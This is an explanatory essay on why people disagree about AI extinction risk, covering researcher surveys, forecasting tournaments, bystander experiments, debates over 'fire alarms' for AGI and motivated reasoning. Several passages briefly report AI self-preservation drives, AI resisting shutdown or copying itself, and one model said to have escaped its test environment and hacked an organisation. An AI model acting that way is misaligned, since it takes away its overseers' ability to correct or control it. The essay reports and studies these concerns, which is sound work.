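Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares, who used the survey as a benchmark, report a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

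Tomas's estimate is at least fifty times lower than the median researcher's in that survey, so he can't claim that it is typical of the field. But half of the researchers answered 5% or less, and they have presumably thought about AI more than most people. The survey doesn't show how many of them had examined the arguments for the danger, which is a separate subject from building AI.

To investigate their reasons, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. According to Field, Gates observed that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. Much of the best-known writing on superintelligence is by philosophers, so the style may have put some experts off before they got to the argument.

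Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections, and turned the most common ones into nine statements for a survey. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

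The table covers seven of the statements. It gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each one, and each group's average answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement in Field's survey | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
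| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

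Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. 57% agreed that some current or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about.

The safety researchers stand out, but apparently only seven of them answered, since all nine of their averages are exact multiples of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the fellowship programme that funded it. Only one in ten of the people invited replied, and those with strong views on either side may have been more likely to take part.

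Field found that the answers formed two clusters, and named them "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought of future AIs as tools tended to think that anyone could turn them off, that the risks were overstated and that AGI should come soon. People who expected AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

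The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents didn't fit neatly into either. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have held both views. The two are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

Field also asked people how well they knew certain terms from AI safety. In the detailed results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 16% or so must have known a little about it. The survey's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of the term. At least 37% had, and probably more, because some of the 63% had heard the name.

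People who don't know the term "instrumental convergence" may still know the idea. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop self-preservation drives, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

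Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not having read the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But scepticism and unfamiliarity could equally be linked because people who are already worried read about safety, while people who find the idea silly do not. People who think astrology is nonsense also know few of its terms, but that is little reason to think they are wrong.

Safety researchers alone could produce the link, because they learn the terms at work and chose the work because they were worried. Suppose 10 of a survey's 100 respondents are safety researchers. All 10 know a certain term, and none thinks the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, 15 know the term and 75 don't, and 40% of each group think the risks are overstated. Overall, 6 of the 25 people who know the term (24%) think the risks are overstated, compared with 30 of the 75 who don't know it (40%).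 The gap is 16 percentage points, even though knowing the term made no difference outside the safety field.

Field's survey included a small experiment, which is a better way to find out whether learning the arguments worries people. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements before and after. The first passage was a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The second came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which focuses on other technologies. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

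Respondents liked Russell's passage best. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test for experts who may have met the arguments before. At the Harvard event, newcomers often raised their estimates, but self-described experts did not.

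### Months of argument

In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people far longer to persuade each other. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI. Although participants had incentives to share their best arguments, neither group changed the other's views much over four months of discussion.

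In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The other eleven were worried specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments were not why their estimates changed.

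The sceptics in this study resemble Tomas. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that they were lazy or had misunderstood the arguments, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. Many sceptics considered even their low estimates of the risk this century worryingly high.

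The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the many large animals that died out when humans arrived. The sceptics put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. If an argument has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%.

The worried group could apply the same arithmetic to survival. If five independent things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity's chance of survival is 33%. This doesn't resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether extinction or survival requires a chain of things to happen. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the worried group began its own account of its position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' account of that position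 left this out. The omission suggests that the sceptics had understood their opponents a little less well than the researchers thought.

Another reader argued that if clever people with excellent forecasting records aren't persuaded by a long argument, it is probably a bad argument. That suspicion is reasonable, but small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations on any subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% described a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

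### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the predictions from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

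Outside AI, both groups made the opposite mistake, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world achieved. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. A forecaster's accuracy had no clear relationship to how worried they were about existential risk.

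So sceptics who relied on slow AI progress have lost part of their case, but that part may not have affected their estimates much. If Tomas raises the first row of his table from 50% to 90%, his risk estimate rises from 0.05% to 0.09%. The superforecasters in the 2023 study already expected very powerful AI this century and were calm for other reasons. Their bad forecast about a mathematics contest is some evidence against their judgement about AI in general, but little evidence about whether people could stop a dangerous system.

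The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

| AI-related catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
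|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Tomas could accept the 2% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and keep his low estimate of extinction, because such a disaster would leave billions of survivors. If one in 40 of these disasters went on to kill everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.05%. With the 10% figure, it would be 0.25%, above his limit of 0.1%.

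The panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters gave the highest estimate even though they tend to be the least worried about extinction.

The sceptics in the 2023 study gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to demonstrations. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If testers found no such abilities, the worried group would become less worried. Yet participants expected the answer to one of the best such questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or roughly one percentage point. Both sides also expected to learn a great deal from whether their own peers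 changed their minds.

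## Taking cues from other people's calm

Most people who aren't sure whether to worry look at everyone else, and relax if they seem relaxed. They do this without noticing, while forecasters who watch for changes of mind among their peers do it deliberately. It works well only if the others have looked into the matter themselves instead of taking their cues from the people around them.

Suppose Ingrid is having lunch with seven other solicitors on a day when the newspapers have reported another warning about AI. All eight read it on the train and felt uneasy, but nobody wants to bring up the end of the world at the table, so each concludes that the others aren't worried. This is another innocent explanation of calm, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance: many people privately doubt or worry, and each wrongly infers from the others' silence that they don't.

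### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three students, and some sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke. 75% of the students who were alone reported it, but only 10% of those with the actors did. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

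If each member of a group of three had been as likely to go for help as a student sitting alone, at least one person would have gone in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%. There were only eight groups, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) used a fire alarm instead of smoke. They told 150 volunteers that the study was about visual attention and set off the alarm ten minutes into a picture-matching task. Some volunteers were alone, while others stood next to a person who either ignored the alarm or walked out. Half of the volunteers did this in a virtual copy of the room, with a computer-generated companion.

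| Who else was in the room | Reported the smoke (1968) | Left when the alarm sounded (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | 52% |
| Two other unsuspecting students | 38% of groups | not tested |
| People with instructions to ignore it | 10% | 18% |
| A person with instructions to leave | not tested | 76% |

Other people can also make someone more cautious. One person leaving was enough to raise the share who left from about half to three quarters.

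Bystanders behave differently in some other emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video footage from several countries, which found that somebody usually steps in when a fight breaks out in public, and that this is more likely when more people are around. This may be partly because a larger group has more people who could step in, even if each is less likely to. If a lone passer-by would step in half the time, and each of ten passers-by only 20% of the time, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of the ten would act. But that can't explain why groups did worse than individuals in the smoke-filled room.

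A fight is also easy to recognise, whereas smoke could be steam. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* summarises a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which the presence of other people made less difference when the situation seemed dangerous. It also lists pluralistic ignorance and fear of embarrassment among several possible reasons why bystanders hold back. The danger from AI is more like the smoke, because even experts disagree about whether it exists, so other people's calm could matter a great deal. But the students had only a few minutes among strangers, while friends have years to ask each other what they think.

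### Evidence or embarrassment

A student may stay seated because they take the others' calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless. Another may think it could well be a fire but stay seated for fear of looking foolish. Each one's apparent calm makes the other more likely to stay seated.

Suppose Ruth is in a smoky room with two strangers and thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire. She assumes that a person would look calm with probability 0.9 if the smoke were harmless and 0.5 if there were a fire. Both strangers look calm, which gives a likelihood ratio of (0.5 ÷ 0.9)², or about 0.31, and lowers her estimate to 24%. But if the strangers are hiding their unease, they would look calm with probability 0.9 in either case. The ratio is then 1, and she should have stayed at 50%. If all three reason as she did, they will end up at 24%, although nobody has learned anything about the smoke.

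Students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire, which suggests they were mistaken about the danger rather than too embarrassed to raise the alarm. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. But they also said they had paid little attention to the other people, which is hard to reconcile with the results. If they misjudged how much others influenced them, they may also have misjudged whether they were embarrassed.

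An earlier experiment by Latané and Darley is better evidence that embarrassment isn't the whole explanation. Participants reacted less to an emergency if they knew that other people were aware of it too. Those people couldn't see what the participants did, so the participants had little reason to fear looking foolish. They may have thought that somebody else would deal with it.

Some of Kinateder and Warren's results suggest that embarrassment held people back. Volunteers in all three conditions later rated the risk about equally, though anyone who had taken a companion's calm as evidence of safety should have rated it lower. A computer-generated companion who ignored the alarm also held people back less than a real one did, perhaps because people don't worry about looking cowardly to a virtual figure. But 68% of people in the virtual room thought the alarm was part of the experiment, compared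 with 20% in the real one, so the two groups may not have been reacting to the same thing.

*Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* reports that people who had been drinking were quicker to help when others were present. Alcohol makes people less self-conscious, which would fit the embarrassment explanation, but it may also make them less likely to notice how others are reacting.

The difference affects what people will say about AI in private. If Ruth treats her colleagues' calm as evidence, she will tell an anonymous pollster that she isn't worried. A colleague who is worried but too embarrassed to say so at lunch will admit it to the pollster. Most Americans do tell pollsters that they are concerned, so many people have worries that embarrassment could keep them from mentioning. But people also keep quiet about things they seldom think about, and a poll can't distinguish people who are holding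 back from people who rarely have AI on their minds.

### Whether people need an alarm

The smoke-filled room experiment entered the debate about AI mainly through *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He couldn't remember a single alarm that had signaled a real fire. Yet people who would sit through smoke get up and leave when an alarm goes off.

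Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows there is a fire, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. After that, nobody looks foolish for leaving. People who hesitate when they see smoke think they are unsure whether there is a fire, but in his view they are unsure how the others would judge them.

Yudkowsky predicted there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, because people would be able to argue about every sign. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, part of what people learned was that chess was easier for computers than they had thought. Even inventors can be wrong about how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible,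 and three years later he ran one. People outside the leading project know even less, so Yudkowsky expected most researchers to keep feeling that it was too soon to act until the chance to act had passed.

To try the test Yudkowsky offered, Ingrid can imagine that everyone else shares her 10% estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel quite different, he would say that uncertainty about AI isn't what is stopping her. That is too quick, because she could feel the difference without being embarrassed at all. A letter to her MP would also be more likely to achieve something in a country where everyone agreed with it.

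Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, replied to Yudkowsky's essay in *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck* (2021), which divides his theory into five claims. People don't like to look frightened, so they take fewer precautions when others can see them. They also look to one another for evidence of danger. As a result, each person in a group sees the others taking few precautions, infers that the situation is safer than it is, and takes even fewer. The fifth claim is that a fire alarm works mainly by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

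Grace tentatively accepted the first four claims and disputed the fifth. She also doubted that people were waiting for an alarm or needed one before they would act. She said she was agnostic about whether there would be an alarm for AI. She thought embarrassment slows a group's response to danger but doesn't stop it.

She first pointed to people who ignore fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even with an alarm ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Kinateder and Warren's results support her, since 82% of people with an unresponsive companion stayed in the room. Yudkowsky could reply that an alarm creates no common knowledge if the person in the next chair ignores it. But then an alarm's effect, like that of smoke, depends on how other people react to it.

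Grace thought that alarms also help in more ordinary ways, such as waking people up or making an unbearable noise. In a school or student residence, someone in authority has decided in advance that everybody must go outside, so people can obey without seeming afraid. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to besides what they smell. The AI equivalent might be a survey of researchers or an impressive new model, and Grace noted that plenty of these already existed.

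She also gave examples of dangers that people acted on without any single moment when the danger became common knowledge. Worry about recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) began with a few people, spread despite opposition from other scientists, and led to a safety conference at Asilomar in California. A few people investigated damage to the ozone layer before an official American report in 1976 prompted bans on the chemicals responsible.

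According to Grace, a group usually becomes concerned in small steps. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. A group can also become less concerned in the same way. Grace and some colleagues once heard a very loud bang in a foreign square. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject, while she quietly looked it up on her phone. Oliver's trainers at the gym reacted in much the same way to the subject of the end of the world.

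Later events count against part of each account. Yudkowsky wrote that until general AI arrived, people would never be able to call it imminent without fear of looking stupid. But by 2026 a Nobel prizewinner could go on national television and endorse a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade. Grace's gradual escalation is hard to find in public opinion, which had barely changed by the spring of 2026. It is easier to see among AI researchers, where some of the most eminent have started to give warnings.

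Grace was unsure that fear of looking frightened was the right explanation. She would find it just as hard to wear a cape in public, or to leave a room full of people to collect hundred-dollar bills falling past the window. People may just dislike standing out. If so, the same reluctance would keep a sceptic quiet in an office full of people who expect AI to kill everyone, and each of them would take the sceptic's silence for agreement. A worried person who suspects that friends are copying one another's calm should also consider that silence may be hiding doubts among people who seem worried.

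### A hundred people who are waiting for each other

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which one person can change what a whole crowd does. Suppose 100 people at a conference are privately worried about AI, and each will say so once a certain number of others have. That number is the person's threshold, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, so the person with a threshold of 1 speaks too. Now that two people have spoken, the person with a threshold of 2 joins in, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

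If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and nothing else changed, the person with a threshold of 0 would still speak, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two speakers. The other 99 people would say nothing all weekend.

The two groups are equally worried. Of the 100 people, 99 have the same threshold at both conferences, and the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Yet a journalist who attended both would describe a panic at one and a lone eccentric at the other, and readers would conclude that the two groups had very different opinions. Public behaviour can therefore be a very poor guide to private views, whether everyone is silent or everyone is raising the alarm.

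An outsider could break the silence at the second conference. If a visitor stands up and says that AI frightens her, she becomes the second speaker, so both people with a threshold of 2 join in and everyone else follows. But if the conference had one person with a threshold of 0 and 99 who each needed to hear from twenty others, no one else would join in after the visitor spoke.

Nobody knows the real thresholds, so the model can explain almost any outcome after the fact. It also leaves out people like Tomas, who won't voice worry however many others do, because he isn't worried. In real life, people mostly see what their own friends do, and one close friend's opinion may matter more than those of twenty strangers.

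People respond to events as well as to each other. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026) describes first thinking about pulling a "personal fire alarm" more than three years earlier, and deciding that the time had come after an employer said to stop writing code by hand. The other reasons at the top of its list also concern what AI could do, not how many people had spoken up. This is closer to Grace's picture than to Yudkowsky's, with different people setting their own alarms and hearing them in different years.

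### What people think that others think

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, says that as late as 2018 he struggled to get other academics to agree on any acknowledgement of existential risk, because they were afraid of looking weird. That year he drafted a paper section on psychological biases that might distort people's judgement of the risk. A prospective co-author asked him to remove it, fearing that AI academics wouldn't know the psychology, and eventually chose not to be named on the paper. Such struggles were a major reason Critch cut his university post to about a day a week in 2022.

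This is one man's account, from memory, of other people's motives. A colleague who thought the risk was nonsense would also have refused to acknowledge it, and might have called the subject awkward to be polite. Critch thinks more people have taken the problem seriously since May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A joint statement is a good way to avoid the threshold problem, because nobody has to speak first. But ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and may have changed more minds than the statement.

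The 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests that they still had some reason to be careful about voicing concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 671 of them answered a question about how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 44% said "to a large extent" and another 11% said "almost entirely", while only 16% said "not much" or "hardly at all". A young researcher who worried aloud could expect many colleagues to think he hadn't understood the field. However, the question was about people in general, and researchers may judge a worried colleague less harshly than someone outside the field.

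To establish pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to ask people both how worried they are and how worried they think others are. They have done this for subjects close to AI risk. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (Syropoulos, 2026) found that Americans underestimate how much other Americans care about future generations. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* covers 3,653 adults in 11 countries and concludes that people can collectively underestimate how many others believe that humans are causing climate change.

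These results don't necessarily show that people are misreading one another's silence, because people tend to guess too low for any large share and too high for any small one. Suppose 73% of a country is worried about AI, and people on average guess halfway between that figure and 50%, or about 62%. They will seem to be underestimating their neighbours' worry, but they would make the same mistake about any similarly large share, such as the share of households with a dishwasher.

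No published survey appears to have made this comparison for extinction from AI. Psychologists made a related comparison for attitudes to AI in general, using an online survey and three laboratory experiments, and found an error in the opposite direction. People consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to use it. If people think everyone else dislikes AI, they aren't staying calm because others seem enthusiastic. However, somebody can enjoy using AI at work and still worry about where it is heading, so the finding is only weak evidence about attitudes to extinction risk.

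### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, and put the risk at more than 10%. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that Coxon's post had 104 million views by the following day and that the *Wall Street Journal* had covered it within hours. Some of those views may have come from people who didn't read the post, and one person can account for several, but few warnings about AI have reached so many people so quickly.

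Ball wondered why Coxon's posts made such an impact when their claims were not new. He suggests the posts may have been the last straw for people who were already uneasy about the speed of change. The reaction is useful evidence about what people had been waiting for. A familiar claim shouldn't have moved them much if they were waiting for better arguments, but it might have if they were waiting for someone else to take the danger seriously in public.

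Coxon acted like the companion who walks out in Kinateder and Warren's study. Hubinger's reply may have mattered more, because he agreed in public while still working at the company, which showed other employees that this was possible. When Hinton defended Hubinger's figure on *Newsnight* the next day, viewers saw the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, lose her professional calm and answer "Wow. Oh my god."

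All of this also gave people information. Someone who had assumed that AI companies privately considered the danger negligible learned that at least one senior employee didn't. Spreading the warnings more widely could therefore raise concern even among people who never take cues from others about how to feel.

It is hard to establish whether concern rose. The CBS News poll, published ten days after the resignation, found more pessimism than optimism about AI, but a single poll can't show a rise. Quinnipiac's poll at the end of the month found more concern than the spring polls had, but it used a different question.

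YouGov's repeated question about AI ending the human race is more helpful. If about a quarter of American adults are liberals, the 19-point rise in worry among them between 2023 and September 2026 would add nearly five points to the national figure. That figure rose only two points between November 2023 and the spring of 2026, so some of the liberals' rise may have come later, perhaps in September. But liberals could equally have become more worried before the spring while moderates became less worried. Without a figure for liberals from August, it is impossible to tell which happened.

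The lack of change among conservatives is evidence against a general alarm. They had access to the same news, so a signal that made worry respectable for everybody should have affected them too. The signal may have made worry respectable only among people who trusted the messengers. Grace observed that people care mostly about criticism from their own community, so a fear can become normal on one side of politics and stay embarrassing on the other.

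Any of several other events could have worried people who had never heard of Coxon. Congressional elections were two months away, and politicians had started to scramble over AI. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* also mentions a leading model whose makers had held back its release that year because of what it could do, and another that had broken out of its test environment and hacked an organisation.

The warnings also didn't produce the agreement that Yudkowsky thinks an alarm would bring. Marcus and Ball soon argued against them in public. People could find a respectable person to agree with whether they wanted to stay calm or panic.

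A better test would have been to ask the same people, in August and again in October, how worried they were and how many of their friends they thought were worried. If embarrassment had been keeping people quiet, their estimates of how many friends were worried should have risen much more than their own worry. A similar rise in both would suggest that Coxon and Hubinger had told people something they didn't know.

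## Wanting it not to be true

Tomas has two daughters, and a worried friend may suspect that he puts the risk below one in a thousand because he can't bear to think what a higher number would mean for them. Unlike the innocent explanations, this one depends on what Tomas wants. People tend to find such explanations convincing about an opponent but insulting about themselves, so the evidence needs careful checking.

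### How a wish becomes a belief

Psychologists have had trouble showing that wishes affect beliefs. Suppose a student does badly on an intelligence test and then says that such tests are inaccurate. He may be protecting his pride, but he may also have good reasons to think he is clever, and therefore to doubt the result. In the 1970s, critics argued that prior beliefs like his could explain the results of all the existing experiments.

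Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered them by proposing a mechanism. When people want to be accurate, they think harder and use the methods that seem most reliable, but when they want a particular conclusion, they use the memories and methods most likely to lead to it. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may remember her successes more easily than her failures, and decide that her record is good.

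She can't believe whatever she wants. Kunda argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept unwelcome conclusions when they can't. They feel objective because they don't realize that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

One of Kunda's experiments controlled for prior beliefs better than most. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot presumably had similar prior beliefs to women who did, but they were no less convinced than other men. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

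An experiment on capital punishment illustrates the limit. Supporters and opponents read about one study that suggested it deterred crime and another that suggested it didn't. After reading a single study, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion, even if they disliked it. They rejected the unwelcome study only after they received a list of criticisms to use.

Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger from AI can easily find such a list, since eminent people have published objections to every part of the argument. The question also leaves a lot of room for judgement. Tomas reached 0.05% by multiplying four probabilities. Suppose he would have doubled his last three answers, to 10%, 20% and 40%, if he had no children. He could have defended those answers just as easily, but his total would have been 0.4%, eight times higher.

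Tomas's friend could try to make him more careful by asking him to justify his estimate. In research that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several errors, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Tomas read the books years ago, so asking him now may be too late.

### Yoshua Bengio's account

The best-documented case in AI is Yoshua Bengio, who accuses himself of it. He shared the Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel prize, for his work on deep learning, and later led the *International AI Safety Report*. He had known for more than a decade about the argument that people could lose control of AI. One of his students, David Krueger, had discussed it with him, and he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the subject.

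In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio wrote that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but kept feeling good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way". He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and he eventually cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also thought a lot about his grandson, who was not yet two.

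Bengio gave a blunter version in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He had been trying to make AI smarter, and people want to feel good about their work. "It's not money," he said. In his view, reason alone is too weak to overcome such an emotion, and only another emotion, love for his children, made him face the danger. He similarly told Fortune that people "don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" if those thoughts threaten their idea of who they are (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*).

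The order of events also fits an innocent explanation. Bengio, like many of his colleagues, thought dangerous AI was a long way off, and he started to worry soon after he saw evidence that it wasn't. Häggström's worry also grew as his estimates shrank, and he doesn't accuse his earlier self of avoiding the issue. People are also unreliable at identifying their own motives. The students in the smoke-filled room seem to have misjudged what had influenced them minutes earlier, and Bengio was looking back over years.

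But his search for ChatGPT's failures supports his account, because it is the kind of one-sided search that Kunda describes. A person with no preference might have spent as much time looking for things it did well.

By January 2026 he had become more optimistic "by a big margin". He now thinks that the methods he is developing at LawZero, a nonprofit launched in 2025, can be used to build AI without hidden goals. He told Goldman that few people who work on catastrophic risks share this confidence. He may well be right, but by his own theory this optimism deserves as much suspicion as his earlier optimism, because it too is reassuring and makes him feel good about his work.

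### Fear and bad news

Bengio wrote in 2023 that on some days he wished he could brush the horrible thoughts away. Anyone who feels like that may find it easier to skip an article about AI than to argue against it. Economists call this information avoidance, turning down free and useful information because of how it would feel to have it.

Investors provide a convenient test of whether people avoid bad news, since they can check their accounts online for free. In 2009 Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi reported that investors checked their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. Economists call this the ostrich effect. A later study of American retirement accounts found that logins fell by a modest 9.5% after the market declined, so most investors who would have looked on a good day evidently still looked. A 2014 study of British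 investors found that they checked more often after daily losses as well as after gains.

Huntington's disease is a closer parallel to extinction. It is fatal and incurable, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A reliable genetic test has existed since the 1990s, but most people at risk don't take it. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2013 that untested people were optimistic about their health and made retirement and other decisions as if they didn't have the disease. Refusing the test can be sensible, though, because a bad result would spoil years of good health without leading to any treatment.

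Ruth may know little about AI because she avoids the topic, or just because she is busy. A friend could test this by offering her a two-minute summary over lunch. If she changes the subject, lack of time is a poor explanation. Avoidance is less likely to explain why Tomas is unconcerned, since he has read the books, or why the sceptical forecasters were, since they typically spent 80 hours on the subject in 2023.

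People may also discount bad news after they have heard it. In two studies that Kunda describes, researchers told some participants that a test had found they had an enzyme deficiency, which the researchers had made up. Those participants rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than did people who believed they didn't have it. But young people usually expect to be healthy, so they had some reason to doubt the result.

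In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported a more general bias. They asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or burglary, told them how common each was, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the true figure was lower than their own than when it was higher.

Critics replied that unbiased people could produce the same pattern. Suppose a woman thinks the average person has a 40% chance of getting a certain disease, and that her healthy habits halve her odds, so that her own chance is 25%. A researcher tells her that the average is really 30%. The researcher counts this as bad news, because 30% is more than 25%. But it is less than the 40% she had assumed, so she lowers her own estimate to about 18%. She looks like an optimist who has ignored a warning, even though her reasoning is correct.

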